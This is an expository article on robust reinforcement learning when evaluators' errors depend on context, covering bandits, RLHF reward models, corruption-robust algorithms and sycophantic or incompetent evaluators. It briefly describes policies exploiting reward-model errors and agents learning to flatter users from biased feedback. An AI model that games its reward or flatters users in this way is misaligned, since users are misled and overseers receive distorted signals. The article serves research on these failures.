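# Robust reinforcement learning when evaluators' errors depend on context

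## How an agent learns from evaluators

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns what to do by acting and receiving a numerical reward for what it did. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must learn while some of those rewards are wrong. The effect of these errors depends largely on where they occur. The reward often comes from an evaluator, a person or program that scores the agent's actions, and an evaluator can be reliable on one kind of question and biased on another. An agent that learns from such an evaluator can go wrong in a way that more data does not correct.

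### Contexts, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. At each decision time, the agent observes the state of its environment and selects an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent picks actions according to a rule called its policy, and it learns by improving that policy. One of the paper's examples is a phone app that decides whether to send its user a health prompt, based on readings such as heart rate and reported stress. A user annoyed by a badly timed prompt may delete the app, so a good policy has to weigh later rewards as well as the next one.

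Much of the theory avoids that complication by using contextual bandits, which are reinforcement learning problems that last one step. The agent observes a context x, such as a prompt, a state or a user, then chooses an action and receives feedback. It then starts again with a new context, which its earlier action did not affect. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them with unknown payouts can find the best one only by playing.

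*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website as a running example. When a visitor arrives, the site picks a headline to show, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Suppose half the visitors come from city A and half from city B. A football headline draws clicks from 60% of visitors from A and 20% of those from B, while a headline about the budget draws 30% and 40%. A site that ignores the city does best by always showing football, and 40% of visitors click. If the site shows football to A and the budget to B, 50% click. The agent therefore aims to learn a policy, a map from contexts to actions, because an action that is excellent in one context may be poor in another.

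The site never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on the headline it did not show. So it has to explore, which means sometimes showing a headline that has looked worse so far, in case the evidence is misleading. Every bandit algorithm is a way of deciding how much to explore.

### Learning from people, AI judges and checkers

Developers of language models have no direct measure of an answer's quality comparable to a website's click count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they build one from people's judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many methods of this kind treat the task as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the model's response as the action.

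Training has three steps and starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good written answers. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of judgements by 1,500 participants in 75 countries. A participant asks who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer is Jacob Zuma. Another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, and the participant prefers this second answer.

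Second, the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, its estimate of how good the response is. In practice it is often a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

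P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every response would change nothing, and comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality.

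Third, the developers train the policy, which is the language model itself, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting version. The reward model learned from a limited set of responses, so without the penalty the policy may learn to produce strange responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, the best known of these, keeps the same assumption about how people choose.

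Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so AI judges now replace people in some training. In Constitutional AI, an early and influential version, a model generates two responses to a prompt and an AI evaluator picks the better one. Those choices then train the reward model or the policy. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can replace the human more fully by testing whether a final answer is correct or whether the code runs as it should, and returning 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues observe that such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality, which leaves out tone, safety and helpfulness. They also warn that an AI judge's biases can distort the training objective, much as a person's can. People, AI judges and checkers are all evaluators, and the scores, labels or comparisons they return are feedback.

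The agent ought to maximise the true reward, written R*(x, a) for action a in context x, but it cannot observe this reward and works with an estimate learned from people's feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as the defining difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. They add in a footnote that a true reward may not exist for matters of taste. This caveat is serious because calling an evaluator biased implies that there was a right answer. That is easy to accept for a sum or a question about who holds an office, but doubtful for a judgement about which of two poems is better.

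### Regret

To judge an algorithm, researchers ask how much reward it lost along the way. Regret is the reward that the agent gave up over T rounds compared with the best policy. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, makes the point that once there are contexts the comparison must be with the best policy and not with the best single action. In symbols, if x_t is the context in round t, a_t the action the agent took and π* the best policy,

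Regret(T) = Σ [ R*(x_t, π*(x_t)) − R*(x_t, a_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

The formula uses R*, so it measures true regret, which is the loss of true reward. An agent can have large true regret even when evaluators give it excellent feedback.

Some regret is unavoidable, since the agent starts out ignorant and has to explore. What matters is how fast it grows. Compare an agent whose regret is √T with one that loses 0.1 per round for ever:

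| Rounds T | Regret √T | Loss per round | Regret 0.1 × T | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

After a hundred rounds, the two agents look the same. After a million, the agent with √T regret acts almost as well as the best policy, though its total regret is still rising slowly. The other agent is exactly as far from the best policy as it was at the start. Theorists therefore count regret of order √T as success and regret proportional to T (linear regret) as a failure to learn.

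The square root arises because the agent loses reward while it learns which action is better. Suppose two actions differ in true reward by a gap Δ. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² trials to see which action is better. Each trial of the worse action loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ, which is less than √T if the gap is larger than 1/√T. If the gap is smaller, the agent may never find the better action within T rounds, but it loses less than 1/√T per round and therefore less than √T in total. Slivkins turns this reasoning into a proof for an algorithm that keeps trying all remaining actions and drops one as soon as the evidence shows it is clearly worse than another. With K actions and no contexts, the algorithm's expected regret is of order √(K T log T).

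### Noise and bias

The proof assumes that the average of the rewards the agent sees for an action approaches that action's true mean. Whether it does depends on the kind of error in the feedback. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, write each evaluator's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise. Noise is error that averages to zero, as when a rater's passing inattention pushes a score up one day and down the next. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same each time an evaluator scores the same action in the same context.

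Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, an accurate one with a true reward of 0.8 and a flattering one with a true reward of 0.5. If a single score is typically off by 0.3 through noise alone, one score of each response is weak evidence of which is better. The average of 100 scores is typically off by only 0.03, and the average of 10,000 by 0.003. Noise therefore slows the agent's learning, but its effect averages out as scores accumulate.

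If the evaluator also adds 0.4 to its scores for the flattering response, those scores average 0.9, above the accurate response's 0.8. Collecting more scores brings the agent's estimate closer to 0.9 and makes it more confident in the wrong ranking. It gives the flattering response and loses 0.3 of true reward each time the prompt comes up. If the prompt comes up at a steady rate, regret grows linearly. Bias does this damage when it favours a worse action over a better one by more than the true gap between them. Had the evaluator added 0.4 to both responses, the ranking would have stayed correct and the bias would have caused no regret.

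The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that in contextual bandits, if the agent's errors in predicting reward go to zero, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. An agent that learns from biased feedback can predict that feedback perfectly, but its errors in predicting the true reward remain.

### Asking several evaluators

One remedy is to ask more than one evaluator and combine their scores by taking the mean or the median. For example, if five evaluators score a response whose true reward is 0.70 and return 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, the mean and median are both 0.70.

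If five evaluators give scores of 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, the mean and median are both 0.70. If the evaluator who gave 0.72 reports 100 instead, through malice or a slipped decimal point, the mean jumps to about 20.6 but the median stays at 0.70. The median is still 0.70 if the evaluator who gave 0.71 also reports 100. With a third score of 100, the scores are 0.68, 0.69, 100, 100 and 100, and the median is 100.

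The breakdown point of an aggregate is the fraction of its inputs that can be bad before they can move it arbitrarily far. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because one bad score is enough regardless of the number of good ones. The median of five scores withstands two bad ones but not three, and its breakdown point approaches one half as the panel grows. Real scores usually have a minimum and a maximum, so one bad evaluator in a panel of five can shift the mean by at most a fifth of the scale's range. These limits help the median much less once three of the five evaluators are bad, because those three can put it anywhere on the scale by agreeing on a score.

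The median is a good defence as long as most of the panel is reliable on the question being judged. It doesn't protect against a bias that most of the panel shares, and a panel that is reliable on most questions may still share a bias on a few.

Ghasemi and Crowley describe the simplest case, an evaluator that marks arithmetic honestly but favours answers that agree with the user's existing opinion on contested topics such as politics. The case assumes that one answer can be better than another even on a contested topic, for instance because it reports the evidence accurately. Suppose 90 of every 100 prompts are arithmetic, and the evaluator judges all of those correctly but only 2 of the other 10. It is 92% correct overall, but an agent that trusted it to that degree everywhere would be slightly too suspicious about arithmetic and far too trusting about politics. Many models of human feedback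 nevertheless use a single reliability figure for each evaluator. Liu and colleagues describe a common model of this kind and object that the same person may be highly reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. Discarding the evaluator would waste 90 good judgements in every 100, while trusting all its feedback equally would teach the agent to flatter users. The agent therefore needs to work out which of the evaluator's feedback to believe, and in which contexts.

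## What methods for global corruption assume and guarantee

Most existing methods for learning from wrong feedback use a model of global corruption, which describes the errors with one number for the whole data set and ignores where they fall. The number may be a budget for the total change to the rewards, the fraction of bad data, or the count of wrong labels. The proofs for these methods show that the agent still learns well when the number is small. A related approach gives each annotator a single reliability that applies to every question.

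### A budget for the whole run

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the budget model, with click fraud as a main example. An advertising platform is learning which advertisement draws the most clicks. One advertiser's bots repeatedly run searches that bring up a rival's advertisement and don't click on it, which makes it look unpopular. Nearly all the traffic is genuine, but the bots can choose when to interfere.

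In the model, every action has an honest random reward between 0 and 1 in each round. An adversary sees these rewards and may replace them. It knows what the agent did in the past, but not which action the agent is about to take. If r_t(a) is the honest reward of action a in round t and r̃_t(a) is the altered one, the total corruption is

C = Σ max_a |r̃_t(a) − r_t(a)|, summed over t = 1, …, T.

Changing a reward from 1 to 0 costs the adversary 1. It may spend the budget C in any rounds it likes.

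A small corruption budget can make an ordinary bandit algorithm fail. An algorithm that drops an action once it looks clearly worse relies heavily on its early observations, so an adversary can get the best action dropped by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to log T. The agent never tries that action again, so its regret keeps growing linearly after the attack ends.

Lykouris and colleagues protect against corruption by running several copies of the algorithm in parallel. The fast copies receive most of the rounds, and the slow ones receive only a few, chosen at random. A copy that receives one round in a hundred also receives about a hundredth of the corruption, which may be too little to mislead it. When a slow copy drops an action, the faster copies must drop it too. The method does not require knowing C, but C multiplies the ordinary regret from learning in its regret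 bound.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a regret bound that adds a term for the amount of corruption instead of multiplying by it. The algorithm works in epochs whose minimum length quadruples each time. At the end of each epoch, it uses only that epoch's rewards to estimate how far each action falls short of the best. In the next epoch, it tries the actions in random order, each a number of times inversely proportional to the square of its estimated shortfall. Actions that look bad get few trials, but the algorithm never drops them. To distort the estimates from a long epoch, the adversary needs an amount of corruption proportional to the epoch's length, and the effect fades in later epochs because the algorithm makes new estimates from new rewards.

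With K actions whose true rewards fall short of the best by gaps Δ, the regret bound of Gupta and colleagues is of order KC plus the sum of 1/Δ, ignoring logarithms. For two actions with a gap of 0.1 and C = 100, this additive bound is about 200 + 10 = 210, while the multiplicative bound of Lykouris and colleagues is about 200 × 10 = 2,000. Gupta and colleagues also measure regret in true rewards, which is the measure that matters here, whereas Lykouris and colleagues use the altered rewards.

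These methods suit a brief attack. If bots use up a corruption budget of 100 in one week and then leave, the total loss stays near 200 however long the platform runs, so the loss per round goes to zero. Researchers have since extended the model to many other problems. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) cites versions for pairwise comparisons and for several cooperating agents, and adds one for ranked lists.

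### Weighting feedback by uncertainty

The algorithms above ignore context. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) handles context by assuming that the true reward is linear. A vector x of d numbers, called features, describes each available action in its context. For the news website, these might record the visitor's city, the hour and the headline's topic. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the agent has to learn the d unknown weights.

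The standard algorithm estimates the weights by regression on past rewards. It then adds a bonus to each action's predicted reward and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to the agent's uncertainty about the action, written u(x), which shrinks as the agent gathers observations with similar features.

A corrupted reward does most damage where u(x) is large. If the agent has 1,000 observations of a certain kind, one false reward barely moves its estimate. If it has none, the false reward largely determines the estimate. He and colleagues therefore give each observation the weight

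w = min(1, α / u(x)),

where α is a small threshold. With α = 0.1, an observation with uncertainty 1 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with uncertainty 0.1 or less gets full weight.

The regret bound follows from this choice in a few steps:

1. A reward corrupted by an amount c can shift the estimate by at most w × |c| × u(x), on the scale that the proof uses. The weight keeps this below α|c|, so all the corruption together contributes at most αC.
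2. Ordinary noise contributes an error of order √d. Setting α = √d / C makes the contribution of corruption no larger than that.
3. The regret is at most of order √d times the sum of the uncertainties u(x) over all rounds. Rounds with full weight add up to about √(dT), which gives regret of order d√T.
4. Rounds with reduced weight add up to about d/α = √d × C, which gives regret of order dC.

The total is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithms. The bounds for earlier methods of this type had a term that multiplied C by √T. The new bound assumes that the agent knows C, or an upper limit on it, because α depends on C. Lykouris and colleagues define C slightly differently. Here, the adversary sees the agent's action before interfering, and C includes only changes to that action's reward.

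The weight depends only on how much similar feedback the agent already has, not on whether the feedback was right. If an evaluator is biased in a common context, the agent soon gathers many observations there, and their weights rise as the agent's uncertainty falls.

### A bias that exhausts the budget

Suppose that an evaluator's scores are off by 0.5 in 10% of contexts, that those contexts come up in 10% of rounds, and that T = 100,000. The evaluator is wrong in 10,000 rounds by 0.5 each time, so C = 5,000. (On He and colleagues' definition this assumes that the agent keeps choosing actions whose scores are wrong, as a misled agent does.) With d = 20 features, the bound has two parts:

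- d√T = 20 × 316, or about 6,300
- dC = 20 × 5,000 = 100,000

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 1 per round, or 100,000 in all, so the guarantee adds no information. Running for more rounds does not help, because C grows by 0.05 per round on average, so dC equals T at every horizon.

The algorithm's settings show the same problem. For C = 5,000, the threshold α is about 0.001. With feature vectors of length 1 and the usual regularisation, uncertainty cannot fall much below 1/√100,000, or about 0.003, by the end of the run. Because uncertainty stays above the threshold, no observation gets full weight, and the agent learns slowly even in the 90% of contexts where the evaluator is reliable.

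The dependence on C is unavoidable. Gupta and colleagues show this with two actions, one always worth 1 and the other always worth 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so the corruption totals C on average. Both actions then return 1 half the time, and the agent cannot tell which is better. Averaged over the two possibilities for which action is better, the agent picks the worse one in half of these rounds and loses C in reward, even if it knows C in advance.

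The argument also applies to a bias that affects every score in particular contexts. Suppose that in the biased tenth of contexts one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the evaluator scores both at 0.5. Each score is off by 0.5, as in the calculation above, and the agent can't tell from the scores which action is better. It therefore loses 0.5 per round on average in those contexts, or 5,000 over the run, which equals C.

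The factor d requires a stronger adversary, one that sees the agent's action before it interferes. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves that regret of order dC is then unavoidable in the worst case, and *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves the analogous result, of order KC, for K actions without features. Suppose one of 20 actions is worth 1 and the rest 0, and the adversary erases the reward each time the agent tries the good action, until its total corruption reaches 5,000. Every action looks worthless until the agent has tried the good one 5,000 times. If the good action is equally likely to be any of the 20, the agent wastes at least 47,500 rounds on average before then. An evaluator with a fixed bias does not react to the agent in this way, so a sharper analysis might reduce the factor d.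 The worst case would still be at least order C, which is linear in T when C is a fixed share of T.

C is seldom known in practice, but the algorithm of He and colleagues can use a guess instead. If the guess is √T, the usual regret of order d√T holds as long as C is at most √T. They also prove that once C is of order √T or more, any algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data has linear regret in the worst case. In the example, C = 0.05T, which exceeds √T after 400 rounds.

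The total amount of corruption also doesn't show how the corruption is distributed. The table compares three ways of using the same total, 5,000, to raise the score of a worse action when the better action's true lead is 0.3.

| Where the corruption falls | Error in the worse action's score | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 100,000 rounds | 0.05 everywhere | None: the better action still leads by 0.25 |
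| The first 10,000 rounds | 0.5, then 0 | Wrong at first, until later honest scores correct it |
| The same 10% of contexts throughout | 0.5 there, 0 elsewhere | Wrong in those contexts for good, at a loss of 0.3 each time |

Ghasemi and Crowley write that all methods in this family assume the agent can recover the clean data in aggregate. The theorems themselves assume less, since they hold for every value of C, but they are useful only when C is small relative to T, which is not the case under a persistent bias.

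The methods work when the condition holds. In simulations in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021), an earlier weighted algorithm that does not know the corruption level C had much lower regret than standard baselines once C reached 180. Because the algorithm is cautious, it did worse than the baselines when there was no corruption.

### A contaminated fraction of the data

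Statisticians often describe bad data by their share of the total. In Huber's contamination model, a fraction ε of the data points may be arbitrarily wrong and the rest are uncorrupted. This suits offline learning, which uses a fixed data set that the developers have already collected.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) applies the global corruption model to preference data. Its basic method fits a reward model by alternating between two steps. It selects the fraction 1 − ε of all comparisons that the current reward model makes most probable, then refits the reward model to that selection. Once the selection and the reward model stop changing, the learned rewards go to a reinforcement learning algorithm that itself tolerates corruption.

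How much the learned policy loses depends on how well the data cover the situations that matter. If the data cover every feature direction well, the loss is nearly proportional to the corruption level ε. Under a weaker condition, one of Mandal and colleagues' bounds grows as ε^¼, so cutting the corruption from 10% to 1% reduces this factor only from 0.56 to 0.32. When coverage is uneven, many reward functions fit the data about equally well, so the method plans for the least favourable of them. The proofs assume linear rewards, so they do not directly cover the large neural networks that developers use as reward models. Mandal and colleagues leave general reward models and online learning for future work.

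*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 conference paper by Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, studies a setting in which the policy changes its environment, as when a recommender system alters its users' tastes. The corruption affects recorded rewards and next states, not preferences. The agent retrains after each deployment, using gradients to adjust its policy. It replaces the ordinary average of these gradients with a robust average that limits the influence of extreme values. The remaining error is proportional to √ε.

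None of these bounds goes to zero as the data set grows, because the fraction of bad labels stays fixed. That fraction can also be much higher within a group of prompts than in the whole data set. If the group makes up a share q of the data and contains all the bad labels, its bad fraction is ε/q. For example, if 8% of all labels are bad and they all fall on a tenth of the data, 80% of the labels there are bad. A reward model flexible enough to fit those prompts separately will assign high probability to the biased labels, so a method that removes improbable labels may remove the honest 20%.

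### Sparse outliers in preference labels

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own correction. Their method, R3M, starts from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If g is the lead in score of the response that the annotator preferred, R3M takes the probability of that label to be

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + δ)),

where δ is a correction for that one comparison. A large δ accounts for a label that contradicts the reward model. Since free corrections could account for any label at all, R3M charges a penalty λ|δ| for each. Training alternates between updating the reward model and computing the best corrections, for which there is a formula:

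δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − g).

Suppose λ = 0.6, so that ln(1/λ − 1) is about −0.4. R3M then applies a correction to a label only if the preferred response scores more than 0.4 below the other. If it scores 4 below, the correction is 3.6. In ordinary training, this label would pull on the reward model with a strength of 1 − P = 0.98, and the correction reduces that to 0.6. In general, R3M caps the pull of any single label at λ, so that a few absurd labels cannot distort the model.

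The cap helps when wrong labels are rare among similar comparisons, but it increases the error when they are the majority. Suppose 80% of the labels on a pair of responses wrongly favour the flattering one, and the reward model can score that pair freely. Ordinary fitting gives the flattering response a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With λ = 0.6, R3M raises the lead to about 1.73 because it caps the influence of the correct 20%, which contradict the fit.

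Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the learned rewards. It is proportional to (4s + constant × N) / n, where n is the number of comparisons, s is the number of bad ones, and N is the number of context–action pairs. As n grows, the error goes to zero if s grows more slowly than n. But if a tenth of the labels are wrong however many are collected, s/n stays at 0.1 and the bound stays above zero.

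The theorem shows that ordinary fitting tolerates a small number of bounded errors, but not that R3M's corrections improve on it. The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n in an objective that averages over n comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. As λ approaches 1, ln(1/λ − 1) falls without limit, so every correction is zero and the method reduces to ordinary fitting.

The evidence for the corrections is experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks with three types of artificial preference errors, and R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 comparisons. On a hopping task with heavy random noise, it reached 65% of the return achieved by training on the true reward, compared with 36% for ordinary training. It also helped when annotators gave too much weight to recent events, which is a systematic error. R3M helped less when the errors fell on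 the clearest comparisons. With about a quarter of labels flipped in this way, it reached 16% to 26% of the true-reward return across the three tasks.

The R3M experiments also used language models and existing human preference data, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Adding R3M to direct preference optimisation raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% in dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarisation. These are modest gains on 800 test prompts per task, and if the judge shared the annotators' biases, the win rates would not reveal whether R3M had preserved them. The method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels as likely errors, and the judge agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the others. R3M suits this kind of problem, in which there are occasional mistakes among many sound labels on similar questions.

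### One reliability for each annotator

Dawid and Skene proposed their model in 1979 for cases in which several people label the same items and nobody knows the right answers. The model gives each annotator a table of error rates, which records how often they give each answer when a particular answer is true. An algorithm estimates the tables and the true answers together:

1. It takes the majority answer to each item as a first guess at the truth.
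2. It estimates each annotator's error rates by comparing their answers with the current guesses.
3. It works out the probability of each possible answer again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

If an annotator is equally accurate whether the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is yes or no, their vote has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.2 and one of 60% gives 0.4, so one annotator with 90% accuracy outweighs five with 60%. Someone who clicks at random has an accuracy of 50% and a weight of zero. The method therefore discounts careless annotators well, provided that their mistakes are independent and the majority answer is a reasonable first estimate.

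Ghasemi and Crowley point out that the model assumes each annotator's reliability is static. The evaluator that is honest about arithmetic but flatters users on politics gets a weight of 2.4 on every question, because it is 92% accurate overall. On politics, its accuracy of 20% corresponds to a weight of −1.4, so its vote should count as evidence for the opposite answer. If most of the other annotators share its bias, the first step gets the political answers wrong, and the second step then lowers the estimated reliability of the honest annotators because they disagree with those answers.

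## What context-dependent bias is

An evaluator that judges arithmetic honestly but flatters users on politics has no single reliability, so Ghasemi and Crowley describe its errors with a function of the context. When evaluator m scores action a in context x,

score = R*(x, a) + β_m(x, a) + noise,

where R* lies between 0 and 1. The bias β_m might be 0 for every answer to a sum and 0.4 for a flattering answer to a question about immigration.

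The equation alone rules nothing out. Whatever average score an evaluator gives, subtracting the true reward leaves some number to call bias. The model becomes useful only if the bias is small in some contexts. Ghasemi and Crowley call these contexts the evaluator's trust region. A context x belongs to it if

|β_m(x, a)| ≤ ε for every action a,

where ε is a tolerance that the designer sets. With ε = 0.05, biases of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.4 on three possible answers put the context outside the region. The condition covers every action because one inflated score can make a bad action look best. Inside the region, the evaluator can overrate a worse action by at most ε and underrate the better one by at most ε. An agent that picks the action with the highest average score therefore loses at most 2ε, or 0.1 in this case, each time. It may lose that much in every round, so a loose tolerance has a cost.

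Each evaluator has its own trust region. If one evaluator is reliable on medicine and another on law, a panel of the two has good feedback on both subjects, even though neither is reliable everywhere.

### Sycophancy and incompetence

Ghasemi and Crowley name two sources of this bias. In contextual sycophancy, the evaluator favors a popular or welcome answer over the true one. In contextual incompetence, the evaluator lacks the expertise the context requires, as when a mathematics specialist judges answers about politics.

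An incompetent evaluator is biased even if it only guesses. Suppose a rater who cannot follow proofs gives each one a random score between 0 and 1. The scores average 0.5 regardless of the proof's quality, so the bias is −0.5 for a perfect proof and +0.5 for a worthless one.

Sycophancy is harder to define because the word covers several kinds of agreement. In the arithmetic-and-politics example, the evaluator agrees with the user. In Ghasemi and Crowley's formula, the bias is proportional to the probability that the social consensus assigns to an action. Their earlier paper, *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026), makes the bias proportional to the agent's own policy, so evaluators reward whatever the agent already tends to do.

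With that earlier version, the bias is no longer a fixed function of context and action. Suppose the bias for a response equals half the probability that the agent chooses it. The agent gives an accurate response, with a true reward of 0.8, 40% of the time and a flattering one, with a true reward of 0.5, 60% of the time. The average scores are then 1.0 for the accurate response and 0.8 for the flattering one. If the probabilities shift to 10% and 90%, the scores become 0.85 and 0.95. The ranking has reversed even though the prompt and the evaluator are the same, and a trust region estimated early in training would be out of date.

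### Noise, poor models and honest disagreement

The simplest model of wrong labels flips each one with the same probability η, as if annotators sometimes hit the wrong key. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why this does little lasting damage. A rule with a true error rate of R disagrees with the flipped labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)R.

With a flip rate of η = 0.2, rules that are wrong 5% and 15% of the time disagree with the labels 23% and 29% of the time, respectively. The better rule still disagrees with them less often, and this holds for any η below one half. However, the flips slow learning. The number of labels in Diochnos's bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², so a flip rate of 40% multiplies it by 25.

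Real mistakes tend to cluster on hard examples. Under instance-dependent noise, the flip rate is a function η(x) of the example. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) notes that annotators are more likely to mislabel poor-quality examples (a blurred photograph, for instance). The Massart model also requires η(x) to stay below some bound less than one half. Most labels for any given example are then right, and a perfect rule still fits the data best.

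However, the ranking of imperfect rules can change. A rule's mistake on example x adds 1 − 2η(x) to its disagreement with the labels, so mistakes on noisy examples count for less. Suppose one rule is wrong on 10% of examples, all with a flip rate of 40%, and another is wrong on a different 5% that have no flips. The first rule's mistakes add 0.02 to its disagreement and the second's add 0.05, so the first rule fits the labels better even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

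*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) uses a weaker condition. The flip rate may also depend on the true label, but the rates for the two labels must sum to less than 1 for each example. If annotators flip the labels of 70% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, positive examples are labeled positive 30% of the time and negative examples 10% of the time, so the labels still carry some signal even though most labels on positive examples are wrong.

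If the evaluator that is wrong on eight of every ten political questions errs equally often whichever answer is correct, its two flip rates on those questions are each 0.8, and it breaks both conditions. For yes-or-no labels, context-dependent bias is therefore instance-dependent noise without the bound that makes such noise manageable.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) applies the idea of instance-dependent noise to comparisons of responses. It assumes that the annotator has a sound preference but that something, such as distraction or malicious editing, then reverses the recorded label. The probability of a reversal depends on the content and the pair of responses. A sycophantic evaluator has no sound preference to reverse, but the resulting labels could look the same as reversed ones.

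Systematic errors can also come from model misspecification, where the feedback is right but the agent's model is wrong. Suppose users accurately score answers of 100, 200 and 300 words at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and the agent fits a straight line to reward as a function of length. The best line is flat, at about 0.53, so the agent does not learn to prefer 200 words. A curved model would fix this, but if the evaluator were biased, a more flexible model would only reproduce the bias more exactly.

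Evaluators can also disagree when each reports their own needs accurately. A beginner scores a long explanation 0.9 and a short one 0.3, and an expert gives the opposite scores. If a developer takes the average, 0.6 for both explanations, as the true reward, each person's scores have a bias of +0.3 or −0.3. Recording whether the user is a beginner or an expert removes the bias, because the true reward can then differ between them.

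### Large biases that do little harm

The size of a bias is a poor measure of the harm it does. The table shows how four evaluators score the same two responses, with noise left out.

| Evaluator | Accurate response (true reward 0.8) | Flattering response (true reward 0.5) | Largest bias, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh grader | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Flatterer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Yes-man | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
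| Reverser | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, this prompt is outside all four trust regions. But the harsh grader still ranks the responses correctly and keeps the gap between them at 0.3. Its bias matters only if different evaluators score different responses. If the harsh grader scores the accurate response and an honest evaluator scores the flattering one, both responses get 0.5.

The yes-man, who gives every action 1.0, has a larger bias than the flatterer but does less damage to a plain mean. If half the panel are yes-men and half are honest, the mean is 0.9 for the accurate response and 0.75 for the other. The accurate response still leads, but by 0.15 instead of 0.3, so the agent needs more data to detect the difference. The median is more fragile, because once yes-men outnumber the honest evaluators, it is 1.0 for both responses and no longer ranks them.

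The reverser has the largest bias of the four and gives 1 minus the true reward. An agent that knows this can subtract the score from 1 and learn as much as it would from an honest evaluator. Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations include evaluators who invert the reward in one half of the context space and are truthful in the other. An agent that gives these evaluators no weight in the inverted half loses useful information. But the boundary between the halves is difficult to find, and an agent that misplaces it will invert honest scores.

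Some adversarial evaluators can't be used this way. In Ghasemi and Crowley's earlier paper, an adversarial evaluator has a bias of about −C × R*, where C measures the strength of the bias. If C is below 1, the evaluator shrinks the gaps between actions but keeps their order, and if C is above 1, it reverses the order. If C is exactly 1, every action scores zero, so the order can't be recovered from the scores.

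### Context that the agent cannot see

The definition makes bias a function of the context x, which the agent observes, but x omits much of what affects a person's judgement. Metz and colleagues treat feedback as depending on a human feedback state, which might include the person's knowledge and exhaustion. Suppose a rater overrates flattering responses by 0.4 when tired, and is tired 30% of the time. If tiredness is unrelated to the prompt, the bias averages 0.12 on every prompt, so a trust region with a tolerance of 0.05 contains no prompts. If the rater always judges medical prompts at the end of a shift, when tired, the bias will appear in the agent's data to depend on whether a prompt is medical.

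In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context, meaning any information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Mood is one example, and the annotator's identity is another, since developers usually pool comparisons from many people.

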